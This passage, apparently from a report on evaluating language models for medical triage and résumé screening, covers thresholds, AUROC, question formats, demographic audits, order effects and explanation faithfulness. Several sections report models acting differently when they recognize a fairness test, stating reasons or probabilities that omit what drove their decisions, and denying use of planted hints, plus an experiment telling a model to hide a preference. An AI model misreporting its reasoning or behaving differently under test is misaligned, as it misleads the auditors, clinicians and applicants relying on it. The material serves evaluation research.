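Changing the threshold helps only if the model gives higher probabilities to the patients who need emergency care. The usual measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the same measure as the AUC in hiring studies. To draw the curve, an evaluator starts with a threshold so high that no patient goes to the emergency department, then gradually lowers it. The curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate, the share of non-emergencies that the model sends to the emergency department. If every emergency ranks above every non-emergency, the catch rate reaches 100% before the first false alarm, and the area is 1.

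For their main analysis, Yamin and colleagues left out 384 cases for which the physicians would have accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24–48 hours. That left 576 cases, of which 64 were emergencies and 512 weren't. There are 32,768 ways to pair an emergency with a non-emergency. An AUROC of 0.95 means the emergency has the higher probability in about 95% of those pairs, counting each tie as half.

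The four models in the main comparison, including GPT-5-mini, had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. They ranked the patients well, so it seems unlikely that they simply missed the warning signs. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) found something similar inside small open models. Information about the emergency was easy to detect while the model processed the case but weaker when it answered.

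ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of the emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. According to the counts in the supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, it raised roughly 50 false alarms, nearly all for patients who may have needed a doctor within 24–48 hours anyway. When the prompt didn't mention the cost of errors, the other three models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

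Which performance is better depends on R, the number of times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary visit. Suppose a cautious model catches all 64 emergencies but sends 143 other patients to emergency care unnecessarily, which is 28% of the 512. Its weighted error total is 143. ChatGPT Health's 33 misses and 50 false alarms give a total of 33R + 50, which is 83 when R is 1, 215 when R is 5 and 380 when R is 10. The cautious model is therefore better whenever R is above about 2.8, and most doctors would presumably set it higher than that.

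Yamin and colleagues also ran an expanded analysis of 1,248 cases, which added the textbook emergencies, further suicide scenarios and the borderline cases. The AUROCs were lower, at 0.88 to 0.94. But this analysis counts 448 cases as emergencies even though the physicians weren't certain the patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. Some of its "missed emergencies" are therefore acceptable answers.

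### Stating the costs in the prompt

If the threshold is the problem, telling the model how serious each type of error is should help. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit increased the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Lowering the threshold alone would usually cause more false alarms, so the instruction may also have made the model's decisions more consistent with its own probabilities.

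Yamin and colleagues tested seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and compared each one with the ratio they inferred from the resulting decisions. The models' responses were uneven:

- GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range when they could reason before answering. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning.
- GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted their thresholds when they had little or no reasoning.
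- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios.

A hospital would have to test its own model on cases its doctors had reviewed, because writing "ten times as serious" in a prompt may not produce a threshold of 0.09.

Asking a model what ratio it uses is even less reliable. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and two other models how they weighed errors in diagnosis. At high reasoning, GPT-5's stated costs matched 58% of its decisions, while costs inferred from its behavior matched 75%. At minimal reasoning, the figures were 24% and 82%. The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap at minimal reasoning. Specifying costs in the prompt moved GPT-5's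 inferred ratio in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings at high reasoning and 25% at minimal reasoning.

### Problems with the threshold explanation

A different threshold doesn't explain all of ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies. At the same false-alarm rate, GPT-5-mini's probabilities give a higher catch rate than ChatGPT Health's 48%, whereas a difference in threshold alone would leave the two rates equal. No single cost ratio can therefore reproduce all of ChatGPT Health's decisions from those probabilities. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a higher catch rate at a given false-alarm rate, because AUROC averages over all thresholds. An AUROC of 0.95 is compatible with a catch rate of only 50% at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

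When the prompt didn't say how serious each kind of error was, all the models in the reanalysis, including GPT-5-mini, behaved as if missed emergencies were worse than unnecessary visits. ChatGPT Health seemed to treat unnecessary visits as worse, even though it ran on GPT-5-mini. OpenAI's hidden instructions might explain the difference. The question format might too, since ChatGPT Health could recommend seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, while the reanalysis allowed only yes or no. Yamin and colleagues couldn't check because the version of ChatGPT Health in the original study is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its configuration.

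The inferred cost ratio also depends on the stated probabilities being calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the patients rated 0.2, for example, need emergency care. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.05 to a group of patients of whom half need emergency care. Even with R set to 10, it will leave them all at home, because 0.05 is below the threshold of 0.09. The error comes from underestimating the risk, but it could be mistaken for giving too little weight to missed emergencies. A hospital could compensate by choosing the threshold from reviewed cases instead of calculating it from R, as long as the model still ranks patients well by risk.

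#### Whether the stated probability guides the decision

A model might state one probability and act on another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues devised a test for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same probability of heart disease, 0.3, but diagnoses only some of them with it. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to have the disease more often than the rest, its decisions must reflect information that the stated probability left out.

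The researchers found such leftover information in all 16 combinations of four models and four diagnostic tasks, though usually in small amounts. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 5% for GPT-5 at high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. So a stated probability is a useful but incomplete guide to the judgment behind a decision. A model that systematically misreported its probabilities could still pass the test.

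A model's medical judgment can be hard to separate from the cost it assigns to errors, even when the model reports honestly. In the study of revealed preferences, models could decline to make a diagnosis. Adding a probability to the prompt changed the medical information they had, but it also made them less willing to decline, which changed the costs inferred from their choices.

In triage, the probability that a patient "needs" emergency care is partly a value judgment because need, unlike the presence of heart disease, depends on how much risk is acceptable. The physicians who disagreed about the asthma patient may have agreed about his chance of getting worse. A model's estimate that he has a 40% chance of needing emergency care could therefore already include a judgment about how serious each kind of error is, and the inferred ratio would not reflect that judgment.

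### How good ranking can hide an irrelevant cue

A high AUROC shows that the probabilities separate emergencies from other cases, but not that they depend only on relevant inputs. Suppose a model's probabilities fall whenever the patient repeats a friend's reassurance:

| Patient | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Not an emergency | 0.05 | 0.03 |

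Every emergency still ranks above every other case, so the AUROC is 1. But if R is 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the model misses every emergency in which the patient repeats the remark. If half of the 64 emergencies include it, the catch rate is 50%, close to ChatGPT Health's 48%, even though the irrelevant remark causes every miss here.

Setting R to 5 lowers the threshold to 0.17, and the model sends all 64 patients. It still relies on the remark, but that no longer affects any decision in this group. The remark could still change the decision for a patient whose probability it lowers from 0.24 to 0.16. An evaluator who checked only the AUROC and the new catch rate would find nothing wrong.

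An irrelevant input can also affect the threshold while leaving the probability unchanged. A model might give a man and a woman with the same symptoms a 0.3 probability of an emergency, then send only the man to emergency care. It would be treating a missed emergency as a less serious error when the patient is a woman. The AUROC can't detect this because it is calculated from the stated probabilities, not the decisions.

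Counterfactual pairs can reveal both problems if the evaluator records the model's probability as well as its decision. A friend's remark that lowers the probability has affected the model's medical judgment, while one that only raises the threshold has affected how the model weighs errors. Yamin and colleagues released the probabilities and decisions for all 16 versions of each vignette, so other researchers can estimate the threshold separately for men and women, or with and without the remark.

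## How the form of the question changes the result

An employer can ask a model to decide whether to shortlist an applicant, score her out of 100, or pick the better of two applicants. A missing qualification can change the model's answer in one of these formats but not in another. A test result therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and output format, and may not hold if either changes.

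Fraile Navarro and colleagues found an extreme case in triage when they gave five models a description of an asthma emergency that the researchers had written. Each model answered freely 25 times and chose from four lettered options 25 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in every free answer but never chose it from the list. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 25 free answers but in only 4 of the lettered ones. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

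The emergency vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study showed the opposite effect, with undertriage more common in free text. In each of those free-text errors, the model told the patient to get care the same day, and the LLMs scoring the answers classified this as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". A format can change the advice or only how evaluators classify it, and the study can't fully separate the two.

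### Six formats for the same résumés

Roy and colleagues, whose 0–100 scores appeared earlier, tested their 210 résumés with six question formats. Each of the 14 jobs has 15 résumés: one with exactly the required qualifications, seven that lack one to three of them, and seven that add one to three preferred qualifications.

| Format | What the model returns |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | Shortlist or reject |
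| 1 to 5 | A suitability category |
| 0 to 100 | A suitability score |
| Evidence checklist | Present, absent or unclear for each qualification |
| Pair | The stronger résumé, or a tie |
| List | A ranking of four résumés |

They called each of the four models 20 times per résumé because answers can vary a little even at temperature 0, where a model takes the most likely token. The next table shows for how many of the 14 jobs the average answer got worse after they removed one or three required qualifications.

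| Model | Yes or no, one removed | Yes or no, three removed | 1 to 5, one removed | 1 to 5, three removed | 0 to 100, one removed | 0 to 100, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 14 |

When three requirements were missing, Nemotron's scores fell for all 14 jobs, but its shortlisting rate fell for only 2. An evaluator who saw only the yes-or-no answers might conclude that Nemotron hardly uses the qualifications. But a finer scale isn't always more sensitive. DeepSeek responded to one missing requirement for more jobs on the 1–5 scale than on the 0–100 scale.

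The table also makes the 0–100 scale look better than it is, because random variation alone can slightly lower an average score but would rarely change a yes-or-no answer that is "yes" in all 20 calls.

#### A lower score and the same decision

MiniMax-M3 gave the résumé for a backend engineer an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the résumé lost evidence of three required skills, and rose to 81.2 when it gained three preferred ones. But MiniMax shortlisted every version every time.

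The results from the two formats are consistent. For each model, Roy and colleagues looked for the score cutoff that best reproduced its yes-or-no decisions. MiniMax's was 53, so a résumé scoring 59.5 would still pass. The missing skills affected MiniMax's score, but its threshold for shortlisting was low. Similarly, a triage model can detect a risk and still not send the patient to the emergency department. The cutoffs for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS were both 73. An employer who switched from one of those models to MiniMax and kept the old cutoff would reject even the original résumé, which has every required qualification.

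For DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, no score cutoff fully reproduces the yes-or-no decisions. The best cutoff matched only 78% of DeepSeek's decisions and 80% of GPT-OSS's, with the shortlisted and rejected groups given equal weight. Yes-or-no answers also hide differences in how much each required qualification matters. Those differences were detectable in only 15 of the 56 combinations of job and model with yes-or-no answers, compared with 39 with scores.

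The evidence checklist lets a recruiter compare each entry with the résumé, but the models varied widely in how often they noticed missing requirements. All four reliably noticed added qualifications. When three requirements were missing, however, MiniMax detected 26% of the missing ones, the lowest share, and DeepSeek detected 87%, the highest. MiniMax's scores had fallen for 13 of the 14 jobs after the same edits, so its checklist could show nothing missing even when its score had dropped. One possible reason is that a résumé can still imply a skill after someone deletes the lines that prove it. For example, a developer who maintains a company's internal services has probably used a database.

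#### Later résumés had an advantage

In the pair format, all four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek, and both chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was more likely to win in that order, but this doesn't necessarily follow, because the models could also declare a tie.

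For lists of four, the researchers tried all 24 orders. The strongest résumé was most likely to be chosen when it was listed last, and its chances fell as it moved closer to the top. Since one résumé in each comparison was better by design, the order could keep the better applicant from getting the interview.

### Demographic tests in hiring, lending and triage

The format can also affect whether a model looks biased. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for charitable aid under names that suggest different races. Asian applicants scored 0.05 points higher than white applicants when the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, but came 0.067 places lower when the models ranked several requests side by side. Both effects are tiny, but an auditor would report favoritism toward Asian applicants from the ratings and discrimination against them from the rankings.

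Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether such reversals also happen in hiring, lending and triage. They took 12 invented cases from each domain and put 40 different names on each case. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, then did three tasks:

- rate each case from 1 to 5
- decide yes or no (shortlist the applicant, approve the credit or escalate the patient to urgent care)
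- rank four cases, with ties allowed

The experiments, including follow-ups, took 40,726 requests. The researchers had planned 36 demographic comparisons: Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones, and women against men, in each combination of three domains and three formats. Even if names had no effect, about two comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After this correction, none of the comparisons remained significant.

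The names may still have a small effect on ratings. Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white names in hiring (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074). Both intervals exclude zero before the correction. In triage the difference was 0.003 points.

The main test was whether the hiring gap between Black and white applicants reversed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17. That range includes a reversal as large as Lukk's, so this test alone provides little evidence about whether the gap reverses.

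#### Planted effects

A null result, meaning no significant difference, can arise because there is no difference or because the study is too small to find one. To check whether their study was too small, Vohra and Ravikiran added differences of known size (in standard deviations) to the triage rankings and ran their usual analysis.

| Planted difference | Recovered difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|
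| 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.17) |
| 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
| 0.25 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.25) |
| 0.50 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62) |

The analysis found the two larger differences but couldn't distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. Lukk's ranking effect of 0.067 places is about 0.06 standard deviations, so the analysis would probably miss an effect of that size.

Planting a difference in the rankings also tests only whether the statistical analysis can detect it. If the models didn't associate the names with a race, even a perfect analysis would find nothing, and Vohra and Ravikiran didn't measure whether the models made that association.

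#### Detection floors and equivalence bounds

The detection floor is the smallest true effect that a study would find 80% of the time. It is roughly

Detection floor = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For the triage rankings, the standard error is 0.083 places, so the smallest effect detectable with that power is 0.23 places, more than three times Lukk's effect.

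An equivalence test asks whether an effect is smaller than a margin that the researcher chose beforehand. It succeeds if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin, and the end of the interval farther from zero is the equivalence bound:

Equivalence bound = |estimate| + 1.645 × standard error

Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's results. The margin for ratings was 0.090 points, which was the advantage of Black applicants in those results, and the margin for rankings was 0.067 places. For the hiring rankings, the estimate was 0.008 and the standard error 0.027, so the bound is 0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027, or about 0.052 places, which is within the margin. The next table gives the same comparison for the gap between Black and white names in all three domains.

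| Domain | Floor for ratings (points) | Published effect ruled out? | Floor for rankings (places) | Published effect ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.064 | Yes | 0.074 | Yes |
| Lending | 0.042 | Yes | 0.132 | No |
| Triage | 0.026 | Yes | 0.232 | No |

(The floor for hiring rankings is slightly above the margin, but the estimate was close enough to zero for the equivalence test to succeed.)

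The researchers disclose that they added 600 lists for the hiring result after seeing the first estimate, because the original 150 were too few. They also changed the statistical model, which narrowed the interval even for the original lists.

In triage, the result for ratings rules out an effect as large as Lukk's, but the result for rankings is inconclusive. Even if the ranking estimate had been zero, the bound would have been 0.14 places, twice the margin. Lowering the detection floor to 0.067 places with the same analysis would take about 12 times as many lists. The models' yes-or-no decisions to escalate patients also showed no significant differences, but the researchers don't report a detection floor for them, so it is hard to say how much that null result means.

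Ruling out an effect of 0.067 places doesn't show that any remaining effect is harmless, because that margin is just the size of an earlier result about charity. An average shift of 0.067 places could mean that one patient in 15 moves down one place, which would matter if only the first patient can see a doctor immediately.

#### An apparent effect of wording

Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded the hiring instructions. With one new version, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants, but a mistake in the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to −0.01. Anyone comparing formats therefore needs to check that each group has the same cases in each format.

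Having the models submit their answers through a software function instead of as text made no clear difference.

### Ties and forced choices

When four applications in a list differed only in the race that the name suggested, Vohra and Ravikiran's models returned a tie every time. A tie is the right answer, but it doesn't show how the models would choose if the software required a winner.

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine fairly small open-weight models on résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. Some résumés had an extra section on community work and interests that hinted at an ethnic background. In the main comparison, the models compared a résumé that had this section with the same résumé without it, in both orders. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs. When the prompt did not allow ties, the models overwhelmingly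 picked whichever résumé came first.

When ties were forbidden and the comparator was an Anglo applicant, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, less than half the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. The disparity disappeared when ties were allowed. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious and attribute it to the question format.

A preference for the first position doesn't fully explain the ratio of 0.39. If one of two applicants must win each time, that ratio means that one group wins 28% of the time and the other 72%. When every pair appears in both orders, a preference for position alone would make each group win half the time. The models must also have preferred something in the text, perhaps a more impressive-sounding activity or the ethnic background itself.

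The preference was probably slight, because when the models scored résumés separately out of 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points. But a forced choice has only one winner, however slightly the model prefers that applicant. An employer may never see the disparity if its software allows ties, but could get the full 28–72 split if the software forbids them.

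The form of the question can also change the measured gender gap. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between pairs of CVs for 70 professions, swapping a male and a female name between the two CVs. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, so men's selection rate was 0.76 times women's (0.431/0.569), which is also below four-fifths. When the same models rated the CVs one at a time, women's average advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations.

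#### Why tie rates differ

Models did not reliably abstain on equally qualified pairs in Castleman and colleagues' test, which seems to conflict with the two newer studies, where models almost always declared a tie. The materials probably explain much of the difference. Vohra and Ravikiran's tied applications were word-for-word copies except for a name or a minor detail, and Chen and Xiao's résumés were identical except for the extra section. Castleman and colleagues reworded the whole résumé, so a model had to recognize that two different texts described the same qualifications.

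The two studies also used different prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran told the models that they could give equal ranks and asked for numbers without explanation. Castleman and colleagues asked for a sentence or two of justification before the answer, which may encourage a model to look for a difference.

Allowing ties may also explain why Vohra and Ravikiran found no reversal. Lukk asked for a strict order, while they allowed ties and didn't test a version that forbade them. They also reran Lukk's requests on their five models. Both effects had the same direction as before, but the intervals were wide and included zero.

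### When the model recognizes the test

Four applications that are identical except for names associated with four racial groups don't look like ordinary recruitment. If a model recognizes the test and answers more carefully than usual, its answers may not predict how it treats real applicants.

Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among requests that differed only in the race suggested by the applicant's name. The median model split the money equally every time. When each request also told a different story, the median model split it equally only 2% of the time, and the average gap between white and other applicants rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognized the first version as a test, or that it may have resembled bias tests in their training data. A third possibility is that they split the money equally because that is the correct answer when the requests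 are otherwise identical.

The larger gap could come from random variation rather than hidden bias. Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, so positive and negative gaps can't cancel out, and random variation makes the average larger. This variation is greater when the stories differ.

Vohra and Ravikiran's design helps here because it includes lists with no racial contrast. They also showed each model its earlier prompt in a new conversation and asked what the prompt was for, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

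| List of four applications | All four tied | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same case, names from different races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same case, different hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different cases, names from different races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different cases, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models tied applicants who differed only in a hobby just as often as those who differed in race, so the ties aren't a special response to race. They also called the hobby lists fairness tests, so recognizing a test might still have caused the ties. Identical content and recognition always occurred together in this experiment, so their effects can't be separated.

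The answers to the recognition question also depended on its format. When the options included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", models chose it for 74% of the lists that had no racial contrast. When they had to describe the purpose in their own words, they suggested it for only 5%. An evaluator who used only the multiple-choice version would greatly overestimate how often the models recognized the disguised tests. Even the open question shows only what a model says afterward, and the model may not have considered the prompt's purpose while ranking.

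Evaluators should put the two versions of a counterfactual pair in separate conversations. When the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested saw only one application, they never described it as a fairness test without prompting. If an evaluator has to show applicants side by side, the applications should differ in realistic ways, and each name should appear equally often on strong and weak applications.

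### Why order effects point in opposite directions

The later résumé had the advantage in Roy and colleagues' study, but the first applicant did in several others.

| Study | Materials | Answer | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | One résumé stronger by design | A winner or a tie; a ranking of four | Later résumés |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Four cases of different quality | A number for each case, ties allowed | The first, by 0.11 places |
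| Chen and Xiao | One résumé with and without an extra section | A winner, ties forbidden | The first, overwhelmingly |
| Rozado | Two CVs for the same profession | A written answer that names a winner | The first, in 63.5% of choices |

Vohra and Ravikiran measured a position effect of 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest demographic effect in their rankings (0.049). But the interval for the difference between the two includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that position has the larger effect.

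The quality of the applicants could explain some of the disagreement. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found that three small models, including GPT-4o-mini, preferred the first résumé when both were strong and the second when both were weak. But the models that Roy and colleagues tested favored later résumés even when every applicant on the list had all the required qualifications, which doesn't fit this explanation very well.

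The answer format is another possible cause. In tests for *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which didn't involve hiring, GPT-5-mini leaned toward the first-listed option when it restated its view freely, and toward the last when it had to pick an option or answer yes or no. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) traces much of one résumé-ranking model's preference for the first résumé to its label, which was always "A". The length of the list may also have an effect. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models favor early options more strongly when the list is longer.

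None of these studies tested its own résumés and models with another study's prompt, so nobody knows which explanation is right. An evaluator has to measure the order effect for the particular screener and can't assume its direction.

#### Ties that hide a preference

A model that picks whoever is listed first, in both orders, might have no preference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets order effects this way and recommends averaging over the two orders. Yin and colleagues show that the order effect may instead hide a preference.

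Suppose a model rates applicant A at 5 and applicant B at 5.1, then adds 0.2 to the rating of whichever applicant is listed first. At temperature 0, A wins when she is first (5.2 against 5.1) and B wins when he is first (5.3 against 5). Each wins half the time, so they seem tied. Now suppose a higher temperature adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first applicant's rating. A then wins 62.5% of the time when she is first, and B wins 87.5% of the time when he is first. Across both orders, B wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals his slightly higher rating.

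Yin and colleagues found such hidden preferences in real models. One model, for example, chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other at the higher temperature. Averaging over both orders is therefore fair to the two applicants but can discard information about who is better.

### Checks before relying on a test

The test should use the format that the employer or hospital will use, including the prompt wording, the scale, the number of applicants per prompt and whether ties are possible. The reasoning setting can also matter. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, the hiring advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, although the intervals overlap. If software shortlists everyone who scores at least 70, the evaluator should count changes in the shortlist and also record the scores.

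If a prompt contains more than one applicant, the evaluator needs to vary their order. Two applicants have 2 possible orders and four have 24, but ten have more than 3.6 million. For longer lists, rotating the applicants so that each appears equally often in each position is enough. The evaluator should look at the results for each position before averaging them. Balancing the orders in a test doesn't protect an applicant whose résumé the employer's software submits only once, in last place. The software would also have to use several orders, or have the model score each applicant separately.

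Evaluators need repeat runs here, as they do when testing wording. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and other surnames. But DeepSeek gave a surgeon's weakened résumé 30 with the surname Damor, from the disadvantaged group, and 70 with the surname Tiwari. Roy and colleagues picked out such examples after seeing the results, and some large gaps favored the disadvantaged group. Scoring the same two résumés many more times would show whether the surname or chance caused the gap.

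Finally, the evaluator should plant an effect that the test ought to find. In triage, this could mean lowering one patient's oxygen saturation enough to require more urgent care. This change has to pass through the model, unlike a difference added to the rankings afterward. If the test can't detect it, a null result for names or wording is only weak evidence that they have no effect. The evaluator should also decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter, and collect enough cases to detect it.

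## Checking a model's stated reasons against its decisions

A recruiter can ask a model why it rejected an applicant, but the answer is just more text that the model has generated, and it can sound sensible while leaving out whatever changed the decision. Asking takes very little compute, whereas the experiments in the previous sections need hundreds or thousands of model calls.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited the applicants' skills, traits and ages, but never their gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender. One explanation for picking the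 younger applicant cited problem-solving skills, and one for picking the older applicant cited experience, so a recruiter who read only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's reasoning. A plausible explanation only has to convince the reader. A model's reasoning is hard to observe, so most researchers test only whether its stated reasons match the inputs that affect its decision.

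*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that an explanation can be complete and correct even if the stated reasoning didn't cause the answer. A doctor can confirm that a triage explanation covers every warning sign and reaches the right conclusion without learning whether the model relied on that reasoning. Finding out requires changing the input, and grading the explanation more carefully doesn't help. Castleman and colleagues came across false rationales in their résumé tests, and in Roy and colleagues' study, MiniMax-M3's checklists could show nothing missing when its score had dropped.

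Models give reasons in several forms:

- Reasoning written before the answer, often called a chain of thought, can affect the decision because the model computes each new token from all the text so far. It can still omit inputs that mattered.
- An explanation written after the answer can't have caused it. It may be accurate anyway, just as a person can correctly say afterward why they turned down a job.
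- A report of the model's own weights, such as "experience counts twice as much as price", is a claim about many decisions. An evaluator can compare it with weights estimated by regression.

### Planted hints and stereotypes

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed early on that chains of thought can be unfaithful, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, which *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) summarizes, they added text to the prompt that suggested an answer. The models' answers shifted toward the suggestion, but their reasoning didn't mention it. In another experiment, which Matton and colleagues reuse, Turpin and colleagues asked ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups. They added a weak detail about each person, such as what the person was doing, so that either answer could look reasonable. The models could then follow a stereotype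 and cite the detail as their reason.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, have the same problem. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes cases in which these models used a hint in their answers but wrote that they had not seen one.

Planted hints are becoming less useful as a test because newer models follow them less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "vanishing signal problem". A model that ignores the hint passes the test even if its explanations leave out other things that affect its decisions. A test of a current model therefore has to use inputs that still affect its decisions.

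### Searching for factors that the reasoning omits

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the search for such inputs in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They use "bias" for any systematic effect of an input on decisions, fair or not. In their hiring test, seven models read 1,336 résumés alongside a software engineering job description and decided whether to interview each applicant. The procedure works as follows:

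1. An LLM reads 30 of the résumés and proposes factors that might affect the decision, such as gender or education. It doesn't see any decisions.
2. Another LLM edits each résumé in two directions. One version might mention fluent Spanish, for example, and the other no Spanish at all.
3. The model under test reasons about each version and answers yes or no.
4. The researchers count the pairs in which the decision changed, separately for each direction.
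5. A further LLM checks whether the reasoning in those pairs cites the factor as a reason. If it does so in more than 30% of them, the researchers drop the factor, because the model is fairly open about it.

The first step produced 260 factors for hiring. The researchers discarded three duplicates and 167 factors whose edits failed a quality check, leaving 90. Failing the check usually meant that an edit had also changed something else.

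#### McNemar's test

The models sampled their tokens at random, so some decisions would have changed even if the two versions had been identical. Random changes should go in each direction about equally often. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether one direction is too common to be due to chance:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of applicants who get an interview only with the factor, and c is the number who get one only without it. Suppose a model judges 1,000 résumés with and without Spanish:

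| | Interview without Spanish | No interview without Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with Spanish | 500 | 60 |
| No interview with Spanish | 20 | 420 |

The 920 applicants whose result stayed the same don't enter the formula. With b = 60 and c = 20, χ² is 40²/80 = 20, and chance would produce a value that large less than once in 100,000 tries. The effect size is the difference in interview rates, (60 − 20)/1,000, or 4 percentage points.

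The researchers also have to correct for the number of tests, as Vohra and Ravikiran did. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by that number, so with 80 factors each one needs a p-value below 0.05/80, or 0.000625. The Spanish example passes easily. If the counts were 45 and 25 instead, χ² would be 5.7 and the p-value 0.017, which is low enough for a single test but not for one of 80.

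#### Results for hiring

The table gives the increase in the interview rate, in percentage points, for each factor. It includes only factors that passed the corrected test and were rarely cited in the reasoning. A range means that more than one version of the factor qualified, such as one that changed pronouns and another that changed first names.

| Model | Female applicant | Name or identity associated with Black applicants | Spanish |
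|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 | – |

A factor marked with a dash may still have had an effect. The model may have cited it too often for it to count as hidden, or the effect may have been too small to pass the test. Karvonen and Marks had already found by hand gender and race effects of 6 to 12 points on the same résumés.

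Strict tests miss small effects, so they undercount the factors that matter. They also tend to overestimate the effects that pass, because a factor is more likely to pass when chance has inflated its effect. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their 3-to-5-point effects as lower bounds because strict tests miss small effects, but the true sizes of those effects may be smaller than reported.

A third of the published confidence intervals across the study's three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions) include zero. These intervals are too wide because the researchers used a formula designed for two separate groups, although each résumé was paired with an edited copy of itself. For Spanish, the published interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7 points. The p-value from McNemar's test implies that roughly 68 decisions changed in favor of the Spanish speaker and 21 against, which would give an interval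 of about 2.4 to 5.6 points.

#### Whether the reasoning really omitted the factor

To check that their procedure works, Arcuschin and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to favor certain loan applicants, and to hide the preference in 40 tests and state it in another 40. The procedure detected 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. In the six it missed, the LLM that checked the model's stated reasons wrongly classified the factor as cited. This LLM agreed with human judgments 84% of the time, and most of its errors were of the same kind.

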